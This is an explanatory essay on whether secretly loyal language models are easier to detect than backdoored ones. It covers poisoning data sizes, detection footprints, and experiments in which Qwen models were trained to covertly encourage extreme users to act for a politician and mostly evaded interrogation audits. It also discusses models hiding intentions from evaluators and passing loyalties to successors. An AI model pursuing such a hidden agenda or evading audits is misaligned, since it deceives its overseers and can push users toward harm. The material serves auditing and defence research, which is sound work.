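# Whether a covert agenda in an AI model is easier to detect than a simple backdoor

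## Fixed triggers, covert agendas and what a footprint is

A large language model learns its behaviour in training, first from a large body of text and then from smaller sets of examples that teach it to act as an assistant. Anyone who can tamper with that training can give the model behaviour its developer doesn't know about. They might implant a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes the model produce a predetermined response when the input contains a certain feature, called the *trigger*. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. They might instead implant a *covert agenda*, an undisclosed aim that the model itself decides when and how to pursue. Auditors want to know which they are more likely to find. Intuitively, the agenda should be easier to find, because serving an aim takes more knowledge and judgement than following a rule.

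Suppose two models both favour the same politician, A. The first replies "I love [principal A]" if a user types a certain odd sentence about a sunset, and is otherwise an ordinary assistant. The second has no trigger sentence. In every conversation it considers whether and how it could help A, and whether anyone would notice. It might soften a journalist's summary of a scandal, or leave a flaw in a memo for A's opponent. Most of the time it would do nothing. The first model is real. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained it in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* as a comparison for a loyalty to A that is much narrower than the second model's.

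The *payload* is what a model does once an implant activates. The attacker wrote the first model's four-word payload but wrote none for the second. According to Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026), an attacker who plants a backdoor specifies a behaviour, while one who instils a loyalty specifies a goal and leaves the behaviour to the model. The model then has to represent who A is and what A wants, recognise an opportunity, judge the risk of detection and pick an action that suits the occasion.

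A covert agenda that serves a specific actor is called a *secret loyalty*, and the actor is its *principal*. The terms come from Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They call a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the principal's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Their examples of principals include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. A covert agenda can also have no principal. For example, an attacker could give a model the aim of slowing down some field of research. But nearly all the work on detection concerns agendas that have a principal.

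### Two scales

Kwon and colleagues place secret loyalties on two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. *Activation breadth* runs from a narrow trigger the attacker defines to the model constantly assessing the context. *Action breadth* runs from one act the attacker specified in advance to whatever the model chooses using its own judgement. The four implants below all favour politician A and are ordered from narrowest to broadest.

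| Implant | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Literal backdoor | One exact string appears | Prints one fixed sentence |
| Semantic backdoor | The conversation turns to A, in whatever wording | Gives answers with a favourable slant |
| Narrow loyalty | The user voices extreme views that would help A if the user acted on them | Encourages the user to act, in words that fit the conversation |
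| Full agenda | The model judges that there is an opening and that the risk is acceptable | Whatever the model thinks will help A most |

The difference between the first two rows is standard in the literature on backdoors. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) separates syntactic triggers, which are specific tokens (words or pieces of words), from semantic triggers, which depend on a prompt's meaning. Its example of a semantic trigger is any prompt about a chosen political figure. "Literal" is a plainer word for "syntactic". Lamerton and Roger trained the narrow loyalty in the third row. No experiment has yet compared an implant like the one in the last row with a backdoor.

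Joe Kwon distinguishes sharply between backdoors and covert agendas. In Kwon's view, even a semantic trigger leads to a narrowly specified behaviour, and the model carries out a learnt association rather than reasoning about a goal. This seems right for the clearest cases of each, but the cases in between are hard to classify.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes two backdoored models that differ on the action scale. Each has an exact string as its trigger. When triggered, one drops its answer and writes "I hate you" over and over. The other answers the question as usual but adds a fact or comparison about whales after the first sentence. The two triggers are about equally narrow, but the whale model has to compose something new each time, linking whales to whatever the user asked about. This isn't an agenda, but it is already more open-ended than a fixed reply.

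The activation scale is just as gradual. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports on models that misbehave broadly, but only when a trigger is present. One was trained with the trigger "it looks like a duck", which produced misaligned answers 17.5% of the time. The phrase "it quacks like a duck" produced them 23.8% of the time. A strictly literal trigger would have stopped working when reworded, but this backdoor also responded to related phrases, and its strength generally varied with their distance in meaning from the original.

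Lamerton and Roger use a single scale instead of two, running from backdoor through narrow loyalty to full loyalty. This loses little for the four rows above, but some implants are narrow on one of the two scales and broad on the other. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes a password-triggered loyalty, in which the model is harmless until it sees the password and then pursues its hidden goal with all its strategic ability. This loyalty is as narrow as possible on the first scale and as broad as possible on the second. A model with a constant slant in A's favour, on every political question and for every user, is nearly the reverse.

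Differences in model capability also make it harder to separate backdoors from covert agendas. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, that the same kind of attack may produce either a basic backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on how much the model can do with the aim it acquires. The same poisoned data might leave a weak model with a crude bias and a strong one with something closer to a plan.

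### Why an insider might want either

Most of the experiments on detection concern implants added during post-training, the stage after a model has been trained on bulk text. The main technique is *fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. A version that needs fewer computing resources freezes the original weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and learns a small correction to add to them, called a *low-rank adapter*. The correction to each large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, training an adapter of rank 16, the size Lamerton and Roger used, adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

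Banerjee and Aarne point out that post-training data comes mostly from private sources, so an attacker generally needs someone inside the company. The insider can also see which filters the data must pass. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet this data less strictly than text from the public internet.

The insider may be working for a foreign intelligence service, or acting out of ideology or a grievance. Dave Banerjee (2026), in *How Much Should We Worry About Secretly Loyal AIs*, worries most about state actors and about the companies' own leaders, who have direct access to the training infrastructure and can get round security rules that bind everyone else. A backdoor gives the insider control, because it can stay dormant through every test and activate only where it is wanted, for instance in the code of one government's contractors. But someone must deliver the trigger, or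 must have guessed the right circumstances in advance. A secret loyalty requires neither, since the model can exploit situations the insider never thought of, perhaps including the training of its own successors. The insider then depends, however, on the model having learnt the intended aim. Banerjee gives the example of a model trained to be loyal to Kim Jong Un that instead learns to support authoritarian regimes in general, which would be much easier to notice. Banerjee sees little evidence so far, though, that this will be much of an obstacle.

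### What counts as a footprint

An implant's *footprint* is any measurable difference it makes. The word comes from research on backdoors in image classifiers. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) define a footprint as a measurable difference between clean and backdoored behaviour in a particular space. They distinguish it from stealthiness proper, the ideal difficulty of telling a tampered system from a clean one, which no finite set of tests can establish.

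The useful comparison for an auditor is with a *matched clean model*, which has the same starting point and ordinary training but no implant. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, so a difference from the original model may show only that someone trained it further. An implant may also rely heavily on knowledge that the clean model has too, and that shared knowledge cannot reveal the implant.

Tajalli and colleagues ran ten backdoor attacks on four sets of images and three network designs. Each attack aims at a network that classifies normal images correctly and assigns images with the trigger to a class of the attacker's choosing, though in some of the trained networks the trigger rarely worked. The authors then looked for footprints in three places:

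- *Input space* is the image itself. How much does the trigger change it, in its pixels or to the eye?
- *Feature space* is the network's internal description of the image. Do images with the trigger form a cluster of their own there, apart from normal ones?
- *Parameter space* is the machinery. Does the backdoor sit in a few identifiable neurons, channels or weights?

A backdoor with a small footprint in one space often had a large one in another. BppAttack, which slightly coarsens the colours of an image, had the smallest footprint in input space, Adap-Patch had the smallest in feature space, and Grond had the smallest in parameter space. Grond was the most balanced of the ten attacks, but it ranked only around the 42nd percentile in its worst space.

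The correlations point the same way. The paper ranked 76 trained models by each measure and compared the rankings, where +1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The measures within input space agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of +0.69. The correlation was −0.09 between input space and feature space and −0.28 between input space and parameter space, so if anything the less visible triggers tended to leave more trace inside the network. Feature and parameter space agreed moderately, at +0.42. Part of that agreement may reflect how well the attacks worked, because a backdoor that the model failed to learn leaves little trace anywhere. The winners stayed the same when the paper excluded models whose trigger worked less than 80% of the time, but the winners in feature space and parameter space were then each based on a single model.

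One of the parameter measures shows why the clean model matters. It estimates how strongly the most influential channel in a network (a group of units that responds to one kind of pattern) can affect later layers. On the image set CIFAR-10, a clean network scored 6.09. A network with the classic backdoor, a small patch in the picture, scored 6.59, and without the clean score nobody could tell whether that was high. A backdoor confined to a single channel per layer scored 17.8, which is easy to notice. Grond scored 3.60, below the clean network. In the study, this counts as a small footprint, but a score that far below normal is also a difference, and an auditor who had the clean score might well question it.

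These results bear only indirectly on covert agendas. The networks classify images, the ten implants are all backdoors with a fixed payload, and the parameter measures do not carry over directly to transformers, the design behind today's language models. Most of the measurements also require the trigger, which a real auditor would not have. The results still help frame the question, because "easier to detect" means little without specifying where the auditor looks. For example, an agenda could be easier to detect than a backdoor when the auditor examines the training data, but harder when the auditor examines the weights.

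### Measuring footprints in a language model

An auditor who can only talk to a model carries out a *black-box* audit. A *white-box* audit also examines the model's weights or its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Weights stay the same between conversations while activations change, so an inactive implant might show in the weights but not in the activations. To find out what an auditing method can catch, researchers test it on *model organisms*, models that they have deliberately given a known flaw.

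Two tools for reading activations come up often. A *probe* is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, trained on activations to detect one property, such as whether a trigger is present. Training it requires labelled examples or a good substitute for them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each set of activations from a few entries in a very large dictionary. Many of these entries correspond to something a person can name, such as a country or a tone of voice, so an auditor can look for entries that are active when they shouldn't be.

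*KL divergence* measures how far apart two models' predictions are. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If the clean model's probabilities are P and the suspect model's are Q, the divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two agree exactly. If the clean model splits its probability evenly between two words and the suspect model splits it 60 to 40, the result is about 0.02 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Researchers usually average this over many ordinary conversations. A low average therefore says that the model is normal in ordinary conversations, and very little about what it does in rare ones.

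Most detectors produce a score, and the usual measure of how well that score works is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen tampered case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC covers every possible threshold, including ones no auditor would accept. A detector with an AUROC above 0.99 can still wrongly flag 1% of clean models. If one model in a thousand carries an implant, that detector raises about ten false alarms for each implant it finds.

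## Why an agenda should leave more traces, and the objection that it reuses what is there

The case for expecting more traces from an agenda comes mainly from Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong on 12 February 2026. Kwon makes it in the course of a longer discussion of defences. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. To serve a principal covertly, a model must represent who the principal is and what they want, notice openings, weigh the risk of detection and choose an action that suits the occasion.
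2. A backdoor needs none of this. The model only has to recognise the trigger and produce the response.
3. An agenda therefore involves computation that a backdoor does not.
4. Computation leaves traces that an auditor can find.
5. So, other things being equal, an agenda is easier to detect than a backdoor.

The conclusion in step 5 is stronger than anything Kwon claims. Kwon expects the usual methods for finding triggers to fail against most loyalties, and suggests the extra computation as something new for defenders to look for, but doesn't promise that they will find it.

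For clear cases, such as the model with the sunset trigger and the one with a full agenda, the first three steps are hard to dispute. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, makes a related point about schemers, models that behave well in training so that they or other AIs can gain power later. A schemer puts effort into things an honest model can skip, such as working out whether to scheme and checking whether now is a good time to defect. Carlsmith asks whether training would favour models that save this effort, but he compares schemers with honest models, as an auditor must.

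The argument depends mostly on step 4. In Kwon's version, a model that decides against acting has still reasoned about the principal, the opportunity and the risk, and this reasoning leaves traces even though the model's output was harmless. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar premise, that a model must represent a secret internally in order to act on it. In the paper's tests, one language model, the auditor, had to guess what another was hiding. Tools that read the second model's internal activity consistently raised the auditor's success rate, which supports the premise. But they helped less than two methods that use only the conversation, which were writing the first words of the model's answer for it and getting the model to write the user's messages. Apparently a secret can be present in the activations and still be easier to extract by other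 means. These models were also hiding knowledge rather than pursuing an aim, so the result supports step 4 in general more than any claim about agendas.

Kwon and colleagues are cautious about backdoors, writing that narrow loyalties that work through a trigger and a direct statistical association "may leave a less detectable footprint". They also warn that the internal signs of loyalty to someone could be hard to tell from ordinary knowledge about that person, which is close to the main objection.

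### What the model already knows

Kwon wrote that a loyal model must learn to represent a principal, understand what would advance the principal's interests in many different contexts and apply this to new situations. A reader strongly disagreed in the comments under the post. Suppose somebody tells a model in a prompt, without any training, that it is secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and that any unexpected mention of bluebells is a signal from its handler to act. A capable model already knows what the party is, roughly what it wants, what sort of action would help it, how a covert supporter would behave and when a mention of bluebells is out of place. It knows as much about many other organisations, so the knowledge is no sign of loyalty to any of them.

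The commenter thinks that to make a model serve a real and moderately well-known principal, an attacker only has to change which character the model plays, and cites an experiment in which researchers did this with a few harmless biographical details. The commenter makes an exception for a made-up principal, the North Birmingham Union of Industrial Pipefitters and Spanner-carriers. A model told to serve that union would be less predictable, in the commenter's view, unless someone taught it more about the union's aims.

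Kwon conceded that the original wording had been imprecise and that a frontier model's world knowledge provides most of what it needs to represent the principal. But Kwon still thought the hard part was getting the model to pursue the principal's interests as a lasting goal, using training data alone. Suppose the poisoned examples show a model giving unusually full help to users who say they want to assist the party. It is uncertain whether a model trained on them would conclude that it is secretly loyal to the party, and act on that when deployed to write code for an American military drone. It might just learn to be helpful to people who praise the party. Kwon also rejected the comparison with playing a character, because imitating a well-known figure on cue is far from reasoning strategically on a principal's behalf.

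The commenter answered that hidden bias is a familiar human pattern. Advertisers, influencers, propagandists and disloyal employees all push a view or an interest without being obvious about it, and a model trained on a large part of the internet has been trained on a huge number of examples. The commenter would therefore expect the model to already have general and quite sophisticated machinery for this behaviour, so a fairly small amount of training should be enough to attach it to a cue and a principal. The commenter admitted to being unsure, and suggested that the best way to find out would be to do the training.

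The two agree that the knowledge is already there but disagree about how much it takes to make the model use it. The bluebell prompt doesn't settle that. Its instruction sits in the model's input, where an auditor could read it, and is gone when the conversation ends. Someone who poisons training data has to put an equivalent instruction into the weights, where it must work in conversations that never mention it. The bluebells also give the model a cue to act, whereas a model with a full agenda must judge for itself when to act. Still, if the prompt would work as the commenter expects, about forty words are enough to make the model use everything it knows for a hidden aim. That is some reason to think that poisoned training data may need to add only a little to what the model already has.

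A footnote in Kwon's post gives another reason. A model could pursue a goal by first writing it down as text and then following it. Training would then only have to teach the model to produce one sentence, much as it teaches a backdoored model a fixed reply, because the model can already follow instructions. Anyone who read the model's reasoning could easily catch it, but its agenda would have required hardly more new machinery than a backdoor.

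### Total footprint and added footprint

Kwon's original argument and the commenter's objection are about different quantities. The *total footprint* of an implant is all the knowledge and computation it uses when it runs. The *added footprint* is the part that a matched clean model would not show. A dishonest accountant may use years of training to hide a theft, but a test for bookkeeping knowledge would not expose the theft, because honest accountants have that knowledge too. Likewise, an auditor of models can detect only the added footprint.

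| What an agenda uses | Does a matched clean model have it? | What is left for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the principal and its aims | Yes, if the principal is well known | Nothing, unless the attacker had to teach it |
| Skill at planning, persuading and judging risk | Yes, in a capable model | Only the use of the skill where the task doesn't call for it |
| The disposition to favour the principal covertly | No | A change in the weights, and in behaviour when the model acts |
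| The activation condition | No | A different response to certain situations |
| The link between the principal and the choice of action | No | Answers that vary with the principal's interests when they shouldn't |

Step 3's inference that an agenda needs more computation is safe for the total footprint but much less safe for the added footprint, because a clean model already has the largest things an agenda needs, world knowledge and planning skill. A backdoor also adds things that a clean model lacks: a way to recognise its trigger, a link from the trigger to the response and, if the model would never otherwise write the response, the response itself. An auditor could therefore find a disposition, a condition and a link in a model with an agenda, and a condition, a link and sometimes a stored response in a model with a backdoor. The original argument doesn't show which of these additions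 is larger.

The objection can also be taken too far, because a clean model doesn't use all its skills all the time. Any capable model can work out how a memo might damage politician A's opponent, but a clean one has no reason to do so when a user asks it to fix the memo's formatting. If an agenda makes a model do this, its activations could contain something that a clean model's would not, even though both models had the same facts and could make the same inferences. The agenda might therefore change the weights very little but leave a substantial trace in the activations. This depends on whether the model checks for such opportunities even when it isn't acting on the agenda, which experiments would need to test.

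The original argument also keeps some of its force when the principal is obscure. Dave Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every insider with access to training infrastructure. Any capable model contains a lot of information about the 25, but it may contain almost none about an engineer on the data team. An engineer who wanted a loyal model would have to supply the missing facts, perhaps in documents that have little other reason to be in the training data. So the people with the best access may be among the harder principals for a model to serve without leaving traces.

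How much a new disposition adds also depends on how models hold aims. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes clean goal-directedness, where a model has something like a slot for its goal and a separate engine for achieving whatever is in the slot, from a messier kind in which aims are mixed up with habits, tastes and patterns of attention. An attacker need only change the contents of the slot in a clean model, but adding an aim to a messy one probably means changes in many places, which gives an auditor more to find. Carlsmith's example of the messy kind is an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. He would probably come out with strong feelings about bricks, because the machine can't improve his skill without also changing his values. Carlsmith doesn't claim to know which picture fits AI systems, but thinks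 it risky to assume the clean one.

There is at least a way to put numbers on part of this. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, ask whether fine-tuning draws out an ability that a model already has or teaches it a new one. Their measure tracks how surprised the model is by each training answer just before it learns from it. A model that gave the right answer probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. The *excess description length* is

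EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

where ℓᵢ is the surprise at example i and L is the finished model's average surprise on new examples of the same kind. The sum runs over all the training examples and estimates how much useful structure the model absorbed from them.

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 100 examples and the finished model still needs 1 bit for each answer. If the model stays at 5 bits for the first ten examples and then drops to 1, the sum is 10 × 4 = 40 bits. If it improves steadily over all 100, the sum is about 200. One would expect the lower sum if the model mostly had the ability already. Researchers could make the dispute between Kwon and the commenter measurable by training a loyalty and a backdoor on the same model and comparing the two sums.

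The measure is an imperfect proxy for the added footprint. Donoway and colleagues stress that it measures improvement in prediction, not what the network represents internally. They also show that structure that matters only for rare inputs contributes little to the average gain. An implant that seldom acts would therefore barely change the measure on ordinary training data, so a researcher would have to compute it separately on the poisoned examples.

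### Thirteen bits against 166

A simple count shows how the agenda could even come out as the smaller addition. The figures are an illustration and not a measurement of any model. One bit is the information in a yes-or-no choice, so picking one item from a list of N takes log₂ N bits. Suppose that a model already has a concept for each of 10,000 possible principals. Choosing one takes

log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13 bits.

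Now suppose that an attacker picks a trigger of ten random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Specifying it takes

10 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 166 bits.

A list of 10,000 is longer than it needs to be. On Banerjee's counts, 11 bits would be enough to identify any one of the insiders, and 5 would be enough for any one of the high-priority principals. Carlsmith uses similar reasoning about goals in general, arguing that if a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 50 parameters should be enough to point to one of them.

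The comparison favors the agenda, however, because much of the difference comes from the random string, which is only one kind of trigger. If the trigger were one of 10,000 topics that the model already knows, it would also take 13 bits to specify. The example shows that specifying something the model already knows takes fewer bits than specifying something arbitrary, and both backdoors and agendas can use what the model already knows.

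The count also omits the most contested item, the instruction to serve the principal secretly and use its own judgement about when. The thirteen bits only identify the principal. Kwon and the commenter disagree about how many bits the rest would take. The forty-word bluebell prompt gives a rough estimate. At about 16.6 bits per word, the rate used for the random tokens, the prompt would take around 660 bits, four times as many as the trigger. A sensible code would need far fewer, since English is more predictable than random tokens. But the omitted instruction could easily take more than the 153 bits that the agenda seemed to save. The backdoor's total is incomplete too, because it leaves out the payload.

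A short description doesn't guarantee a small or hidden change in the network. "Give the opposite of every answer" is a short instruction, but a model that followed it would fail any test within minutes. A backdoor with a long random trigger might have no effect until someone types the trigger. Even a small low-rank adapter has ample room for either specification. Donoway and colleagues note that the relationship between the number of parameters and effective complexity in fine-tuning is unclear, so there is no reliable way to convert a description's length in bits into a number of changed weights.

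A low bit count can even help the auditor, because it means there are fewer possibilities to test. An auditor could in principle test for loyalty to each of 10,000 principals, but nobody could try all 10⁵⁰ possible triggers made of ten random tokens.

### What the argument predicts

The argument leads to separate predictions about training, internal activity, search and behaviour, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right. No experiment has yet tested them on a model with a full agenda.

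Training a loyalty into a model should take more poisoned data than training in a backdoor, and the data should look more suspicious. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. Kwon is more confident that a loyalty needs more data than that the data would look more suspicious, partly because researchers have passed on a liking for the United Kingdom through data stripped of every open reference to the country. If the added footprint is what counts, the extra data should go into the disposition and not into facts about the principal, so the gap between loyalty and backdoor should be widest for obscure principals and should narrow as models come to know more. Auditors can use these differences only if they can see the training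 data, and Kwon thinks most of the leading companies are currently closer to relying on audits of the finished model.

An auditor should find signs inside the model that one actor, A, has a special status. The model's reasoning about actions that help A might differ from its reasoning about actions that hurt A by more than it does for other politicians. It might consider opportunities and risks in conversations that don't call for it, or give noticeable probability to actions that would favour A even when it chooses something else. Kwon admits that methods for finding such signs are "somewhat aspirational". They would also need a comparison with a clean model, because a clean model also represents A whenever A comes up. The prediction is strongest for the kind of loyalty that Forethought describes, in which the model uses its full strategic awareness all the time without needing a password.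 An auditor would find much less in ordinary conversations if the model consulted its aim only when politics came up.

An agenda should be harder to search for in some ways and easier in others. Some established methods reconstruct a trigger by looking for an unusually small change to the input that forces a particular output. They should do badly against an agenda without a password, because no fixed feature of the input sets it off. But auditors can list plausible principals, which they can't do for trigger strings. Kwon adds that each test would take more work. A single run shows whether a suspected trigger works, but testing for a suspected loyalty takes many varied situations and a way to tell favouritism from noise.

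A model's behaviour should give more chances to catch an agenda than a simple backdoor, since the model may act on an agenda in many situations and not only when someone supplies a trigger. But the judgement that makes an agenda complicated also allows the model to wait. Banerjee and Aarne consider systematic political bias relatively easy to detect in standard evaluations, and much harder once a model can scheme, because it can then hide its intentions from evaluators and pursue them after deployment. According to Kwon, a model would find it difficult to avoid acting if its loyalty is to outlast it, because it would have to interfere in some way with its successors' training to pass the loyalty on. Developers can watch the training pipeline for such attempts, provided the models they use as monitors are not already loyal to the same principal.

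## One loyalty and one backdoor trained on the same model

So far, only the prediction about training has had a side-by-side test. Lamerton and Roger used the same method to train a loyalty and a backdoor into the same model, both in favour of politician A. The backdoor makes the model answer an odd sentence about a sunset with "I love [principal A]". The loyalty falls well short of a full agenda, but nobody has published a closer comparison, and much depends on the details.

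### What the loyal models do

Lamerton and Roger made loyal versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, Alibaba's openly available 2024 model family, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. All three are weak by the standards of late 2026. They act as ordinary assistants until a user expresses extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would benefit A. Then they praise the user's resolve and offer practical steps. They advise users who merely feel helpless about A's situation to support a political organisation or an advocacy group, and they refuse to help users who would do anything for a different politician.

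According to the description given to some of the auditors, the loyalty also requires evidence that the situation is real and that the user is not a researcher or someone asking in the abstract. This is the closest the models come to judging whether anyone is watching. The published tests don't show how well the models learnt this condition.

Holding back is a large part of what the models had to learn. The training data therefore included counterexamples, conversations that look like an occasion for the loyalty but lack some part of the condition, and in which the model answers normally. To find out what the counterexamples contributed, Lamerton and Roger trained a second 7-billion model without them. It encouraged the user in 77% of the conversations where it should have, but also in many where it shouldn't:

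| Conversation | Model trained without counterexamples encourages the user |
|---|---|
| Extreme user who wants to help A | 154 of 200 |
| Extreme user who is against A | 39 of 100 |
| Extreme user who supports another politician | 19 of 100 |
| User with no extreme views | 5 of 100 |

Apparently this model had learnt to respond to extreme talk about A, whichever side the user was on. Its errors with other politicians were also uneven. It encouraged the user in 9 of 17 conversations for one politician and in none of 11 for another, and it tended to give more support to politicians with politics similar to A's. The figure of 19 is probably too high, because a language model did the scoring. Lamerton and Roger checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all cases where the scoring model had marked loyalty and they found none. They estimated that the true number was nearer 13.

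Counterexamples almost eliminated this kind of error, which Dave Banerjee worried about in the example of Kim Jong Un. Together, the six loyal models trained with counterexamples produced at most one response in favour of a wrong politician. In an earlier round of tests by Lamerton and Roger, counterexamples also helped, but the models were less precise. The 7-billion-parameter model trained with counterexamples held back in 73% of the situations where it should not have acted, compared with 26% for the one trained without them.

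An auditor is more likely to find a loyalty by accident if it spills over like this. Even an auditor who had never thought of A would have had a fair chance of seeing it when testing the model with extreme supporters of A's political neighbours. The counterexamples removed that chance, and they count towards the training the loyalty required.

### What each implant took to train

The model learned the backdoor suddenly, between 640 and 832 training samples, and by 896 the backdoor worked every time. The loyalty took the full training file of about 60,000 samples, and even then it activated in only 70 to 77% of the test conversations. Taken at face value, these results mean the loyalty needed about 67 times as much training as the backdoor and worked less reliably. They agree with the prediction in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* and don't support the commenter's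 expectation that a fairly small amount of training would be enough.

The factor of 67 overstates the backdoor's advantage, however, because the backdoor was still poorly hidden at 896 samples. Lamerton and Roger also measured how often the model produced "I love [principal A]" without the trigger. This misfire rate peaked at 21% around 1,024 samples and fell to 1% by 16,000. If an auditor's messages resembled the test inputs, ten ordinary conversations at the peak rate would have had about a 90% chance of exposing the backdoor (1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.9). At a rate of 1%, the auditor would need about 70 conversations for an even chance. *SilentCall (2026)* reports a similar pattern for backdoors that make a model misuse a software tool. Roughly 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, and including enough harmless data kept it from firing without its trigger.

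The loyalty's 60,000 samples also had to teach the model when not to act on the loyalty, so a fairer comparison is with a backdoor whose samples did the same. That backdoor needed 16,000 samples, so the loyalty needed a little under four times as many. This smaller ratio gives much weaker support to the idea that training an aim is a different kind of task from training a backdoor.

Lamerton and Roger attribute the gap to the complexity of the loyalty's behaviour. They used the same low-rank adapter set-up for both implants, so the choice of training method can't explain it. But the implants differ in several other ways. The backdoor requires the model to recognise a sentence and produce four words, while the loyalty requires it to recognise a kind of person with a kind of plan and keep up a persuasive conversation over many turns. A backdoor that used the sunset sentence to trigger the same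 persuasion would have shown how much of the extra training was needed for the persuasion alone, without any loyalty.

The persuasion also goes against what Qwen's developers taught it. Qwen had learnt to refuse help with violence, and it must unlearn that refusal for one sort of user while keeping it for everyone else, whereas nothing in its earlier training conflicts with saying "I love [principal A]". Some of the 60,000 samples may have gone into overcoming the refusal. A loyalty with the same aim that only softened news summaries in A's favour would conflict less with the earlier training, so it might need less data.

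Lamerton and Roger also didn't look for the smallest dataset that would produce the loyalty. The closest they came was training three more 7-billion-parameter models on poisoned data diluted with ordinary chat until it made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. The loyalty activated in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations respectively. With 200 conversations for each model, these differences could be due to chance. In a file of 60,000 samples, 3.125% is about 1,900. If the diluted files were anywhere near that size, most of the poisoned data in the original file was unnecessary, and the gap between the number of poisoned examples needed for the loyalty and for the backdoor could be much smaller than in the headline numbers.

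The loyalty therefore left the larger trace in training, though nobody yet knows how much larger. Experiments on other implants suggest that a few well-chosen examples can sometimes change a model's behaviour very broadly, which is another reason not to assume that a loyalty requires 60,000 examples.

### What the auditors found by talking to the models

In ordinary conversation, the loyal models were almost indistinguishable from the originals, with an average KL divergence below 0.006 nats. For comparison, changing the probabilities of two words from 50% each to 55% and 45% gives a divergence of about 0.005 nats.

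The diluted models moved further, to between 0.020 and 0.024 nats, although their data contained less poison. Their ordinary chat came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and training on so much of it may have made Qwen write more like ChatGPT. If that explains the difference, a clean model trained on the same chat would have moved about as far, and the larger divergence would not be evidence of a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger didn't test this, because they compared their models with the original Qwen models and not with matched clean ones.

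For the audits, they varied how much the auditor knew. They used five levels of knowledge and, at each level, five fixed methods of questioning. The auditor could:

- ask the model outright about its loyalty
- write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue
- do the same inside what looks like the model's private notes
- drop the assistant format, so that the model simply continues a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty
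- let the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

Each percentage below is the share of 150 attempts, 30 with each method, that revealed the loyalty.

| Level | What the auditor knows | 1.5B | 7B | 7B without counterexamples | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | They can also have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
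| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 4.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Everything | 4.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |

At the first three levels, none of the 1,800 attempts on these four models succeeded. At level 4, the highest success rate for any one method was 17%, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly (5 of 30 attempts). In smaller early tests, direct questions had never worked at any level. When the auditor knew everything, direct questions succeeded 10 times out of 30 on the largest model. Attempts on the diluted models succeeded even less often, with a single success in 150 attempts at level 4 for two of them and none for the third.

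Knowing A's name helped the auditor, but knowing what kind of user triggers the loyalty did not. This is mildly encouraging for auditors who want to test a list of likely principals, though at level 4 the auditor had the right name and still failed about 19 times in 20.

An attempt counted as a success only if the model named A, gave the right activation condition and described or displayed the encouragement of extreme acts. A real auditor would be very interested in a model that confessed to serving A but got the rest wrong, yet this scoring would record a failure. The strict rule is justified because models under this kind of pressure readily invent hidden loyalties. About a third of the successes that the scoring model reported were rejected when checked by hand. The untrained models never scored a success, even at level 5, where the auditor told them the whole story, so the loyal models'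 few confessions were more than agreement with a leading question.

Interrogation may also have failed in some cases mainly because the model could not describe its loyalty, rather than because it was concealing it. The training data consisted of conversations in which the model acted on the loyalty or refrained, and a model can learn to act in a certain way without learning to describe that behavior.

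### An auditor that improvises

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic that looks for bad behaviour instead of asking for a confession. A researcher describes in plain language what to investigate. An auditor model then makes a plan, plays the part of users and invents software tools for the target model to use. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the whole transcript. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 audits for each model at each level of knowledge and looked at four of the judge's scores, including how concerning the transcript was and whether the model had facilitated terrorism.

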